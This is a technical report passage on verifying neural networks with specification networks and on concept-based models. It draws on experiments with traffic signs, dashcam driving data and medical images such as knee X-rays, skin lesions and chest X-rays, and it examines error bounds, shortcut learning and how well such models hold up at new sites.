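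To cover all stop signs, someone would have to write pixel constraints that hold for every image containing a stop sign and for no others. They would have to allow for signs of any size, at any angle, in shade, under snow or partly behind a branch. Calling the sign "a red octagon" doesn't help, because "red octagon" would also have to be defined in pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who could write such constraints would not need machine learning, because the constraints would already detect stop signs.

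### Specification networks

Xie and colleagues replace the missing definition with a second neural network, g, which they call a specification network and train only to recognise stop signs. The property for the driving network, f, becomes "if g detects a stop sign, f must decelerate". Both networks are known calculations on pixels, so a solver can work with them.

The researchers write such properties in the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, or NESAL. An assertion has a condition on the inputs, a list of network calculations and a requirement:

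{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

- The first part gives both networks the same image.
- The middle part stores the driving network's output as y₁ and the specification network's output as y₂.
- The last part requires the car to decelerate if the specification network outputs "yes".

An assertion can include several specification networks or use one network twice. For example, an assertion of robustness to small changes compares f's output for a photograph with its output for an altered copy.

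To check an assertion, the program gives every unit in both networks its own variable and encodes how each variable depends on the previous layer. It then adds the negation of the requirement, in this case that g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". Xie and colleagues pass the result to Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks. Marabou accepted only one network at a time, so they extended its input format and made it track which network each variable belonged to. The solver's core needed no substantial changes.

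This splits the original question in two. The solver determines mathematically whether f always brakes when g fires, but only testing can show how often g recognises real stop signs.

### Experiments with digits and traffic signs

Xie and colleagues tried three properties on handwritten digits and on ten kinds of German traffic sign:

- **Recognition:** if the specification network detects a particular digit or sign, the tested network must give the same answer.
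- **Confidence:** if an image resembles the training data, the tested network must be confident in its answer. The specification network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and redraws it. It redraws familiar images well, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar one.
- **Equivalence:** two networks must give almost the same outputs for every image.

The networks were tiny. In the traffic sign task, the tested network had three hidden layers of 12 units each, the specification network had three of five units each, and the images were only 16 × 16 pixels. The researchers trained five sets of networks and ran 2,200 checks on a laptop processor, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per check.

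| Property | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Counterexamples, except for one check that ran out of time | Proved for every network |
| Confidence | Counterexamples in every check | Counterexamples in every check |
| Equivalence | Counterexamples in every check | Counterexamples in every check |

Only 50 of the 2,200 checks produced proofs. The researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties and mainly wanted to show that the method works with an existing solver. They think the traffic sign networks passed because the images had such low resolution.

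Verification would also produce a proof if the specification network never detected a sign, because no image could then violate the requirement. Before relying on a proof, an approver should therefore test the network on pictures of real signs to confirm that it detects them.

The autoencoder made the counterexamples more informative for developers by making them look much more like digits. When the researchers removed it from the confidence property for digits, the solver often returned random noise, and none of the counterexamples looked close to the original data.

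### How detector errors affect the guarantee

Suppose a solver has proved that a car brakes on every image in which a stop sign detector fires. The car can then fail to brake at a sign only if the detector misses the sign. This gives an upper limit:

P(sign and no braking) ≤ P(sign) × P(detector misses it | sign)

If signs appear in 5% of frames and the detector misses them in 2% of those frames, the limit is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1% of all frames. At 30 frames per second, that is up to 108 frames per hour of driving. All 108 could come from one sign that the detector missed for 3.6 seconds, so the team should count missed signs as well as missed frames.

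The real failure rate may be lower, because the car may brake at some signs that the detector misses. But the team cannot lower this limit by multiplying it by the driving network's own error rate, because that would assume the two networks make independent mistakes. A sign behind a branch, for example, is hard for both.

The proof covers every image, but the 2% miss rate comes from a sample. If the detector missed 20 signs in 1,000 independent test images, its true miss rate could be as high as about 2.9% at 95% confidence, which raises the limit to 0.15% of frames. If snow raised the miss rate to 20%, the proof would still be valid, but the limit in snow would be 1% of frames.

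False alarms cause a different problem, because the property requires the car to brake for them too. If the detector fires on 2% of frames without a sign, false alarms make up 1.9% of all frames. A car that satisfies the property has to brake on all of them, which could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. If the driving network correctly ignores even one false alarm, the proof fails.

Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms. The table shows this with invented figures for five detectors, assuming signs appear in 5% of frames.

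| Detector | Signs missed | False alarms in frames without a sign | Limit on frames with a sign and no braking | Frames with needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Strict | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Sensitive | 0.5% | 10% | 0.025% | 9.5% |
| Always fires | 0% | 100% | 0% | 95% |

Suppose the property to be proved is that a car brakes whenever a concept detector fires. If the detector never fires, any car satisfies the property, and if it always fires, only a car that brakes all the time does. An approver therefore needs the detector's miss rate and false alarm rate along with the proof.

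When a proof fails, someone has to inspect the counterexample. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends this for specifications that include an image generator, because the counterexample can show whether the generator or the tested model is at fault. With a stop sign detector, the counterexample can likewise show whether the detector or the driving network is at fault. The driving network needs correcting if the image contains a real sign, and the detector needs correcting if it contains a red advertisement. After retraining either network, the team has to repeat the proof, and a retrained detector also needs its error rates measured again.

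### Limiting the proof to realistic images

If the counterexample is random noise, neither network's behaviour on it matters much on the road, so the team can restrict the proof to realistic images. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder for this, but its reconstruction error does not show how much of the real data the restriction includes.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) instead uses a flow model, a network that turns random numbers into images by a reversible calculation. The model can therefore also turn an image back into numbers and estimate how probable that image is. *VeriFlow* builds its model from operations that solvers such as Marabou can handle. The most typical images correspond to a simple region of the random numbers, which the verifier can search.

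On small pictures of digits, restricting the search to the most typical 1% of images turned the counterexamples from noise into recognisable digits. But a proof for that region would cover only 1% of real images, by the flow model's estimate.

Even if the region contained 99% of real images, the remaining 1% could raise the limit on braking failures by up to one percentage point, ten times the 0.1% in the earlier example. Unusual scenes are the most likely to fall outside the region, and they may include the cases a safety team worries about, such as a person in a wheelchair at night.

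Abu Zaid and colleagues also compared Marabou with ERAN, a program that calculates ranges. Both verified digit classifiers with up to 15 layers in seconds, although Marabou was up to 70 times slower. When they enlarged the set of inputs, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a set that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds. These proofs covered only part of the most typical 1% of inputs.

### Proving that a property usually holds

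For some properties, a proof without exceptions is unrealistic. No classifier can be robust to small changes everywhere, for example, because some inputs lie right beside the boundary between two answers. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, instead check that the requirement holds with at least a chosen probability k whenever the condition does:

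P(requirement | condition) ≥ k

This needs a model of how often each input occurs, which developers can learn from data. The program finds the inputs that meet the condition and calculates what share of them, weighted by probability, also meets the requirement. In the second version of the one-number example, the detector fires when x is above 0.5 and the car brakes when x is above 0.6. If all values of x are equally likely, the car brakes in 0.4 / 0.5 = 80% of the cases where the detector fires.

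A probabilistic proof adds a term to the earlier limit:

P(sign and no braking) ≤ P(sign and no detection) + (1 − k) × P(detection)

The moderate detector fires correctly on 4.9% of frames and falsely on 1.9%, or 6.8% in total. With k = 99%, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.17% of frames. This result is only as reliable as the model of the inputs. Morettin and colleagues demonstrate their method on properties such as fairness and robustness, and say several obstacles remain before it can handle large systems.

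### A red-light rule on dashcam images

Manginas and colleagues verified larger networks by calculating ranges. Their system has two networks that receive the same dashcam image. One estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and the other chooses between accelerating and braking. The rule is to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the outputs obey it is

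P(brake) + P(accelerate) × P(no red light) × P(no car in front)

If the probabilities of braking, a red light and a car in front are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The researchers add this formula to the end of the two networks and treat the whole system as one network. They count an image as robust if the result stays above 0.5 for every permitted change to its pixels.

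The experiment used 3,143 frames from 22 videos, at 240 × 320 pixels. On the test frames, the detection network was 97.2% accurate and the action network was 96.3% accurate.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Test frames verified as robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Checking each frame took about 0.09 seconds. In another experiment, Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image to check just a small digit classifier. The faster method is somewhat less precise, so some of the frames it leaves unverified may be robust too. Approximating the rule itself seems to matter little. On sums of five handwritten digits, calculating ranges for the rule verified 76.7% of cases, compared with 78.3% when a solver handled the rule exactly.

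The permitted changes were very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image differ by about 0.004, and the largest change in the table is about a quarter of that.

The rule also depends on the detection network's output. If that network misses a red light and assigns full probability to a clear road, the probability of obeying the rule is 1 even when the car accelerates. Manginas and colleagues trained both networks on the same frames, so both could make the same mistakes. The researchers also kept only frames in which the car's recorded action was consistent with the rule.

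### Reading concepts from the tested model

Some methods take concepts from inside the model they are checking, which avoids training a separate detector for each concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) does this with CLIP, the vision-language model described earlier. The method converts the tested model's internal representation of an image into CLIP's and compares the result with descriptions such as "a photo of a metallic object". A typical property is that if the model predicts "truck", the image must match "wheels" better than "ears".

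The concept scores and the prediction come from the same 512 internal numbers. The solver therefore needs to analyze only the model's last layer, not the pixels or earlier layers, and each check took at most a few seconds. But the properties held only in small regions of the internal space. For trucks and cars, some of the regions without violations contained just one valid input.

The guarantee is also limited by the quality of the conversion to CLIP's representation. The tested model mistook one picture of a plane for a ship, while CLIP identified the plane correctly from the picture. But when the researchers gave CLIP's classifier the converted version of the model's representation, it also classified the plane as a ship, so the model's mistake had carried over into the concepts meant to check it.

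In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) train small linear classifiers to read concepts such as "red" and "octagonal" from a traffic sign network's hidden layers. They then search for slight changes to an image that make the network break a rule, such as "a red octagon is a stop sign". This search can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

Developers can also retrain the network on the counterexamples. Dankworth and colleagues tested this on models that had learned to rely on coloured rectangles added to the pictures of signs. Retraining raised one model's F1 score from 13 to 94 out of 100. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses altered images but no concepts, raised it to 93, so most of the improvement did not depend on the concepts.

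They also warn against judging a model by how many rules it obeys. If a model relies on the coloured rectangle and its "red" and "octagonal" concepts never activate, it never breaks the rule about red octagons, so it can score perfectly on that rule without using it.

### When a model passes a check on its own concepts

The problem is worst in a neuro-symbolic predictor, whose inference layer applies the rules automatically. Suppose an approver asks for a proof that the car stops whenever the model's "pedestrian" concept is active. The inference layer guarantees this for any extractor, even one that activates "pedestrian" for red lights. The check is circular because the model has already applied the rule to those same concepts. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrongly learned concepts undermine this kind of verification.

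Such a proof contributes little, as its limit on failures shows. The merging extractor from the earlier driving example never outputs "pedestrian", so it misses 100% of pedestrians, and the proof allows the car to fail to stop for every one of them. Human labels would reveal this miss rate immediately, but the proof alone does not.

A separate pedestrian network avoids the circularity only when the faulty concept can violate the requirement being checked. The table shows three checks on a model with the merging extractor. The condition in each check is that either the model's own concept or a separate network detects a pedestrian. The table assumes the separate network is perfectly accurate.

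| Requirement | Using the model's own concept | Using a separate network |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops | Proved | Proved |
| The model's "pedestrian" concept is active | Proved | Counterexample |
| An ambulance in an emergency does not proceed | Proved | Counterexample |

All the proofs in the middle column are trivial because the model's "pedestrian" concept never activates. In the last column, the first proof is correct and useful because the car does stop for pedestrians, although the model mistakes them for red lights. A company that wants to reuse or display the concepts therefore has to verify them as well as the car's actions.

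### Why the labels and the network should be independent

The limit on braking failures holds for any detector, even one that makes the same mistakes as the driving network. But the team has to know the detector's true miss rate in the conditions where the car will drive.

This again requires human test labels. If a vision-language model misses 10% of stop signs and the detector copies that model's labels exactly, testing the detector against more of the same model's labels will show no misses. The limit on braking failures will appear to be zero when it is actually 0.5% of frames.

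Training the two networks on separate data protects against shortcuts that both might otherwise learn. Suppose every stop sign in the training images stands beside a white line on the road, and both networks learn to look for the line. The detector then does not fire at a stop sign without a line, and the car does not brake, so the property still holds. Test images from the same source would not reveal the fault.

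Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on a different dataset, and preferably with a different architecture and training settings. The different dataset matters most in this example, because networks trained on the same data could all learn to rely on the line, even if their architectures differ. A separate network also makes the solver more useful, because the solver can find a counterexample if the driving network misses a sign that the specification network recognises.

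The specification network needs concept labels of its own. If developers trained it only on stop and go labels, it could confuse pedestrians with red lights just as the tested model might. Verification therefore still requires labelling, but it lets the approver concentrate on the few concepts named in the safety properties. Testing those concepts still takes many images. Showing that the detector misses at most 0.1% of stop signs requires about 3,000 independent pictures of signs with no misses, by the 3/n rule given earlier.

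### Legal requirements

EU and US rules for high-risk systems do not appear to require concept-level evidence. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements in areas such as accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight, but does not prescribe concept labels or formal proofs. US requirements depend on the sector. A developer could still offer concept tests and proofs as part of a wider safety case.

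Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators, or testing organisations such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks. This would give them a detector that the developer had not trained. But if the network were public, developers could train their models to brake exactly when it fires, and the models would then miss any signs the network misses. The regulator would have to keep measuring the network's miss rate on newly labelled images.

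## Results in medical imaging

Radiologists and dermatologists record intermediate findings before making a diagnosis, so medicine already has concept vocabularies and, in some datasets, concept labels. Researchers have shown that a model trained on these findings can match an ordinary network on knee and skin images from the same source as the training data. Few have run the tests an approver needs most, which are tests at another hospital or on data with a built-in shortcut.

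### Grading arthritis in knees

In 2020, Koh and colleagues trained their knee model on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The data comprised 36,369 X-rays from 4,172 patients, with each X-ray showing one knee at one visit. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The model predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of osteoarthritis severity, which the researchers reduced to four levels from 0 to 3.

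Radiologists had also recorded 18 more detailed findings. The model used ten of them: joint-space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) at four positions each. The other eight, which included cysts, were absent from at least 95% of the training images, and adding them made the predicted grades less accurate.

The table gives root-mean-square errors, which count large mistakes more heavily than small ones. Grade errors are in grades, and concept errors are in standard deviations. The standard network has no concept outputs, so the researchers trained a linear probe to read the concepts from its internal values.

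| Model | Grade error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Concepts learned as a side task | 0.425 | – |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 |

The best bottlenecks reduced the grade error by about 5%. All the models started from the same kind of pretrained network, so the gain came from the human concept labels. The network that learned the concepts as a side task also improved, so the gain did not depend much on the bottleneck. The labels helped more when images were scarce, and the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network.

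Correcting the two most useful concepts to match the radiologists' values had a larger effect, reducing the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But part of this gain may come from how the labels were made. Radiologists assessed the findings other than joint-space narrowing only in patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the dataset recorded these findings as zero for everyone else. A zero can therefore mean that a radiologist had already given the knee a low grade, and entering it as a correction may give the model part of the answer.

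The experiment simulated the corrections and involved no practising doctors. Its training and test images came from the same collection, so the results do not show whether concept labels would help at a new hospital. Ordinary networks have also advanced since the experiment. *KneeFS-Net* (2026) describes a network with 0.8 million parameters that matched networks 9 to 35 times its size at grading images from the same collection.

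Correcting a model's concept predictions helps much less on some tasks than on others. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulated a clinician who corrected every concept the model got wrong and changed no others. This raised the AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.011 for breast masses. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that corrections do not consistently help when medical images differ from the training data.

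### Skin lesions from a new clinic

The most direct test of human concept labels at another hospital concerns melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that can resemble a harmless mole. It builds on a model from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 magnified skin images with established criteria, such as "grey patterns" for melanoma and "only one pattern and only one colour" for moles. The model predicted which criteria each image met and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma criteria.

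The concept-based model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. The models differed more clearly in which parts of the image they used. In maps of the pixels that influenced the diagnosis, the average value inside the lesion was 35.9 times the value outside it for the concept-based model, and 4.1 times for the ordinary network. This is encouraging because rulers and surgical pen marks beside a lesion are known shortcuts. But the concept-based model's training also included a separate penalty on which parts of the image it used, so the concept labels may not explain the improvement.

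In the follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested whether this advantage carried over to a new clinic. They used images of 3,635 lesions, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, and kept every image from one clinic out of training.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, familiar sources | Balanced accuracy, new clinic |
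|---|---|---|
| Trained with concept labels | 86.5% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary network | 83.6% | 77.1% |

The concept-trained model's small advantage disappeared at the new clinic. The 95% confidence intervals there extend about five percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit or harm, but it gave no evidence that the labels protected the model.

The 2024 design could learn only from labelled images and had generalised poorly, so the researchers added a separate output that predicted the diagnosis directly. This let them train on unlabelled images as well, but the diagnosis could now depend on features that none of the criteria described. The study therefore did not test a strict bottleneck, and the criteria shown to a dermatologist may not be the reasons for the diagnosis.

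A model built around human concepts can still learn a doubtful rule. Daneshjou and colleagues rebuilt an existing skin cancer model around 22 SkinCon concepts and recovered its original performance, but the new model treated a scar as a sign of a benign lesion, contrary to clinical expectation. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) describes a way to remove rules based on misleading features such as rulers and dark image corners. People supply examples of the feature so that the model learns it as a concept, then rewrite the inference layer to stop using it. The paper also introduces ConfDerm, a deliberately confounded skin dataset for testing such repairs.

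### Dermatologists working with the model

Both melanoma studies also tested whether the model's explanations helped clinicians. In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases. Their average balanced accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the model's diagnosis, and 73.2% when they also saw the criteria and where the model had found them. The last increase was not statistically significant. In a general study of decision support, Bogani and colleagues likewise found that explanations gave no significant gain over the predicted label alone.

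The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model by about 18%. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63% without. That difference could be due to chance, but more trust without more accuracy would be a poor result for safety.

The 2025 study had a better outcome. Seventy-six dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation, a significant difference. Chanda and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the new system showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them. The average gain was modest, however, at less than half an image out of the 16 that each dermatologist judged. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

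The dermatologists also saw the same images in both phases, always with the explanation second. The researchers think it unlikely that the dermatologists remembered the images, but any improvement in the second phase could have come from looking twice rather than from the explanation. The study also differed from ordinary practice, where most lesions are clearly benign and doctors know the patient's history.

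Eye tracking gave some evidence that the dermatologists did not simply accept the model's answer. With explanations, their eyes paused on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the model and 16.7 when they agreed. The pattern was similar without explanations.

### Chest X-rays with the shortcut reversed

The strongest test on chest X-rays used deliberately misleading training data. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) built five such datasets from X-rays and five from skin images. In one X-ray dataset, all the training images of collapsed lung tissue came from patients of one sex, and all the training images of fluid around the lungs came from patients of the other. The test images reversed this link, so a model that relied only on the patient's sex would get every training image right and every test image wrong.

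The other X-ray datasets used age, race, body position or the source of the image in the same way. The training sets had 1,800 to 5,000 images and the test sets 260 to 1,000. Each task had two equally common answers, so guessing would score 50%. A score well below 50% shows that the model is following the shortcut.

The researchers' own model, KnoBo, is a concept bottleneck model that takes its concepts from medical texts. They built it in four steps:

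1. The language model GPT-4 read passages from the medical database PubMed and wrote 150 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there lung collapse?"
2. Another language model read the radiologists' reports in a separate X-ray collection, MIMIC-CXR, and recorded whether each report implied the concept. The skin images had no reports, so a version of GPT-4 that accepts images wrote captions for 56,590 of them.
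3. A simple classifier for each concept learned from these labels, using features from a medical image network that the researchers had pretrained.
4. A linear inference layer learned to combine the 150 concept probabilities into a diagnosis.

The last step includes a penalty for weights that contradict medical knowledge:

penalty = average of |tanh(w) − s|

Here w is the weight that links a concept to a diagnosis, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The sign s is +1 if a language model classifies the concept as counting for the diagnosis and −1 if it classifies it as counting against. If s is +1, a weight of 2 adds about 0.04 to the average and a weight of −2 adds about 1.96.

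The table gives average accuracy over the five misleading datasets of each type, and over five ordinary datasets with a random split.

| Model | X-rays, link reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, link reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained network, fully retrained | 17.0% | 70.2% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Same network frozen, with a new linear layer | 30.7% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
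| Network trained on the concept labels, no bottleneck | 55.1% | 67.0% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| KnoBo's concept list with a side channel | 30.6% | 74.7% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| KnoBo | 58.8% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 78.1% |

(The paper gives KnoBo's average on the misleading skin data as 70.5%, but its five results average 71.9%.)

KnoBo was far more accurate than the fully retrained network when the link reversed. On ordinary X-rays it was almost as accurate as the frozen network, but on ordinary skin images it was about six percentage points less accurate than the fully retrained one. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to having fewer skin images for teaching the concepts.

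### Where KnoBo's gain came from

The table's other rows help separate the possible causes. On X-rays, freezing the pretrained network instead of retraining it added about 14 percentage points. Training the network on the concept labels added another 24, even though the model could still use any feature. KnoBo's bottleneck then added only about 4. On skin images, the same steps added about 5, 7 and 13 points, so the bottleneck mattered more there.

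None of the labels came from people annotating images for this purpose. The X-ray labels drew on findings that radiologists had recorded during their normal work, and the skin labels came entirely from a machine. KnoBo is therefore good evidence that concept supervision helps when the labels come from a separate collection without the misleading link, but it does not show that paying specialists to label images would give the same benefit.

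The medical texts raised the scores only slightly. When GPT-4 wrote the questions without any documents, the score across misleading and ordinary data was 72.9% for X-rays, compared with 73.7% for the PubMed list. For skin images, the scores were 77.7% and 78.2%. The texts are still useful for inspection because they let a doctor trace each concept to its source.

A pretrained network can sometimes produce a large gain without any concepts. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) includes results from a similar chest X-ray experiment by Yan and colleagues. When sex was the misleading feature, an ordinary network scored 21.7%, and features from BioViL, a pretrained medical model, scored 71.6%. When the misleading feature was age, the scores were 3.3% and 9.4%. Researchers who compare a concept model built on pretrained features with an ordinary network could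 therefore credit the concepts with a gain that came from pretraining.

### Concept models that kept the shortcut

KnoBo's average hides some failures. The table shows accuracy on individual datasets after the link reversed.

| Misleading feature | Fully retrained network | Frozen network | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (X-rays) | 30.9% | 46.7% | 78.6% |
| Race (X-rays) | 48.2% | 71.4% | 79.0% |
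| Image collection (X-rays) | 0.1% | 6.8% | 52.3% |
| Body position (X-rays) | 2.7% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| Age (X-rays) | 3.2% | 11.4% | 38.8% |
| Hospital (skin) | 10.0% | 27.1% | 77.5% |

When the shortcut was age or body position, KnoBo did worse than guessing, so it still relied on the shortcut. Body position is a realistic example, because patients who cannot stand have their X-rays taken lying down. The concepts themselves may carry the shortcut. If a finding is more common in older patients, even an accurate detector for it gives the inference layer information about age.

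Two other concept-based designs offered much less protection. One used KnoBo's concept list but added a side channel that let the model bypass the concepts, and it scored about the same as the frozen network without concepts. The other, LaBo, chose its concepts separately for each dataset using the misleading training data, so the shortcut influenced which medical terms it used. On the skin images with hospital as the misleading feature, LaBo scored 8.6%, slightly below the fully retrained network.

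These tests are harsher than most real moves to a new hospital, because the misleading link held for every training image and was then reversed for testing. Ordinary networks can do well under milder conditions. *CheXternal* (2021) tested eight chest X-ray models, trained on images from Stanford, on 420 X-rays from another institution and found that they performed as well as radiologists or better. The researchers suggest that larger and better datasets may explain why these models did better than the pneumonia network described at the start of this report.

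### Giving the model a radiologist's rules

A more recent chest X-ray study takes its inference layer partly from an expert. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, trained on most of a set of 40,083 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with 11 findings and six possible labels. A radiologist marked the link between each finding and each label as strong, weak or absent. The model then treats the diseases as causes of the findings:

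P(finding) = 1 − (1 − λ) × Π(1 − η)

- λ is the probability that the finding appears without any of the listed diseases.
- η is the probability that a disease the patient has would produce the finding, and the product covers all such diseases.

Suppose λ is 0.05, and pneumonia and heart failure produce cloudy areas with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. A patient with both diseases has a 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 71.5% chance of having cloudy areas. To diagnose a new image, the model uses Bayes' rule to compare how well each combination of diseases explains the predicted findings. Training can adjust the strength of a link between a disease and a finding, but cannot add a link that the radiologist ruled out.

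| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.683 |
| Bottleneck with a learned decision tree | 0.736 |
| Disease-to-finding model with learned links | 0.763 |
| Disease-to-finding model with the radiologist's links | 0.797 |

All four used the same type of pretrained network, so pretraining does not explain the differences. The concept labels and the form of the inference layer account for the rise to 0.763, and the radiologist's table accounts for the rest.

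The labels limit what an approver can conclude from this result. A program extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same reports by matching phrases that radiologists had chosen, so errors in a report could affect both. Some findings, such as "infection", are close to being diagnoses themselves. Rafferty and colleagues tested the model only on images from MIMIC-CXR, so it is unknown whether the radiologist's links would help at another hospital.

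### Missing and disputed findings

Even a perfect concept extractor cannot make up for findings missing from the concept list. The criteria for moles include "melanoma simulator", a label for moles that can show features of melanoma. In the 2024 model, two melanoma criteria were enough for a diagnosis of melanoma, so it would misdiagnose a mole that truly had two of them. A dermatologist who recognises a simulator must be using something that the other criteria do not capture.

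*DermKG* (2026), which links 48 skin concepts to 113 diseases, recommends judging concept-based systems against the most their vocabulary could reveal about the diagnosis. A team can then tell whether it needs a better concept extractor or a longer list of concepts. Adding concepts does not always help, as the rare knee findings showed, but if a team leaves out cysts because they are uncommon, no one can correct the model about them.

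Experts may also disagree about which findings are present or matter. In the 2024 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues compared the criteria that pairs of clinicians chose to explain their diagnoses of the same image. They scored the overlap as twice the number of shared criteria divided by the total number the two clinicians chose. If each chose two criteria and they shared one, the score would be 0.5. The average was only 0.28, and the median was close to zero, so about half the pairs had no criterion in common.

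The model's average overlap with the clinicians was 0.27, which the researchers describe as strong alignment. The model agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard for checking whether a concept is right. Some of the disagreement may be about which criteria to mention, since a clinician can notice a feature without citing it. To measure disagreement about the concepts themselves, several specialists would need to mark every criterion as present or absent in each image. Without such labels, one doctor's correction may replace a value that another doctor would have accepted.

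## Results in automated driving

Developers of driving models can write traffic law into the inference layer, while many medical teams have no agreed rules to use. Researchers studying reasoning shortcuts have tested such models mainly on BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset mentioned earlier. On this dataset, concept labels improve the learned concepts, but many remain poor, partly because of the dataset and the rules.

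### Scenes, actions and reasons

In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) built the BDD-OIA dataset from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. To get scenes in which the right action is not obvious, they selected 22,924 five-second clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked which of four actions were possible (moving forward, stopping or slowing down, turning left, and turning right) and chose from 21 explanations, such as "traffic light is green" or "obstacle: person". Models receive only the last frame of each clip.

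Published counts of each explanation differ. The table by Xu and colleagues lists 5,255 frames with a rider as an obstacle and 233 with a car. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the same 21 numbers in the same order but assigns them to different explanations, giving 233 frames with a rider and 5,381 with a car. The 2026 version is more plausible for busy traffic.

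Later researchers use the explanations as concept labels, but Xu and colleagues intended them to cover only objects that affect the driver's choice, so a pedestrian on the pavement does not count. The training frames contain eight pedestrians on average, yet at most 1,539 frames in the whole dataset, or 7%, have the label "obstacle: person". The concept therefore means "a person is a reason to stop", which is narrower than "pedestrian present".

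The concept labels are tied to the action labels. The 2026 network's average concept F1 was 40.1 out of 100 when it received the correct actions as an extra input and 35.3 when it received predicted actions.

### The added traffic rules

Marconato and colleagues added rules to BDD-OIA in their 2023 paper:

- The car may move forward if the light is green, it can follow the traffic ahead, or the road is clear.
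- It must stop for a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle, and it cannot stop and move forward at once.
- It may turn left if there is a left-turn lane, a light that allows the turn, or a car ahead turning left. It may not do so if there is no lane on the left, an obstacle in that lane, or a solid line.
- The rule for turning right is the same with the sides reversed.

Nine concepts bear on moving forward and stopping. Among the combinations that the rules permit, 280 mean "stop", seven mean "forward" and one means neither. Each turn depends on six concepts, and seven of their 64 combinations allow it. If the training data contained every combination, the number of maps that fit the task labels would be

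7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ × (7⁷ × 57⁵⁷)²

This is about 10⁹⁰³, compared with 27 for the simple stop rule used earlier.

### Scores for actions and concepts

The table gives F1 scores out of 100, since accuracy can hide failures on rare concepts. Marconato and colleagues ran the first six models. CBM-AUC, designed by Sawada and Nakamura, is a bottleneck model with additional unlabelled concepts. The last two networks predict concepts as a side task, so their actions do not have to follow from those concepts. The developers of these two networks reported the scores.

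| Model | Labels used in training | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy penalty | Actions | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog | Actions and concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy penalty | Actions and concepts | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained alone, with the rules applied afterwards | Concepts | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | Actions and concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |
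| Network by Xu and colleagues | Actions | 63.2 | – |
| Network by Xu and colleagues | Actions and concepts | 71.8 | 20.8 |
| Attention-based network (2026) | Actions | 69.8 | – |
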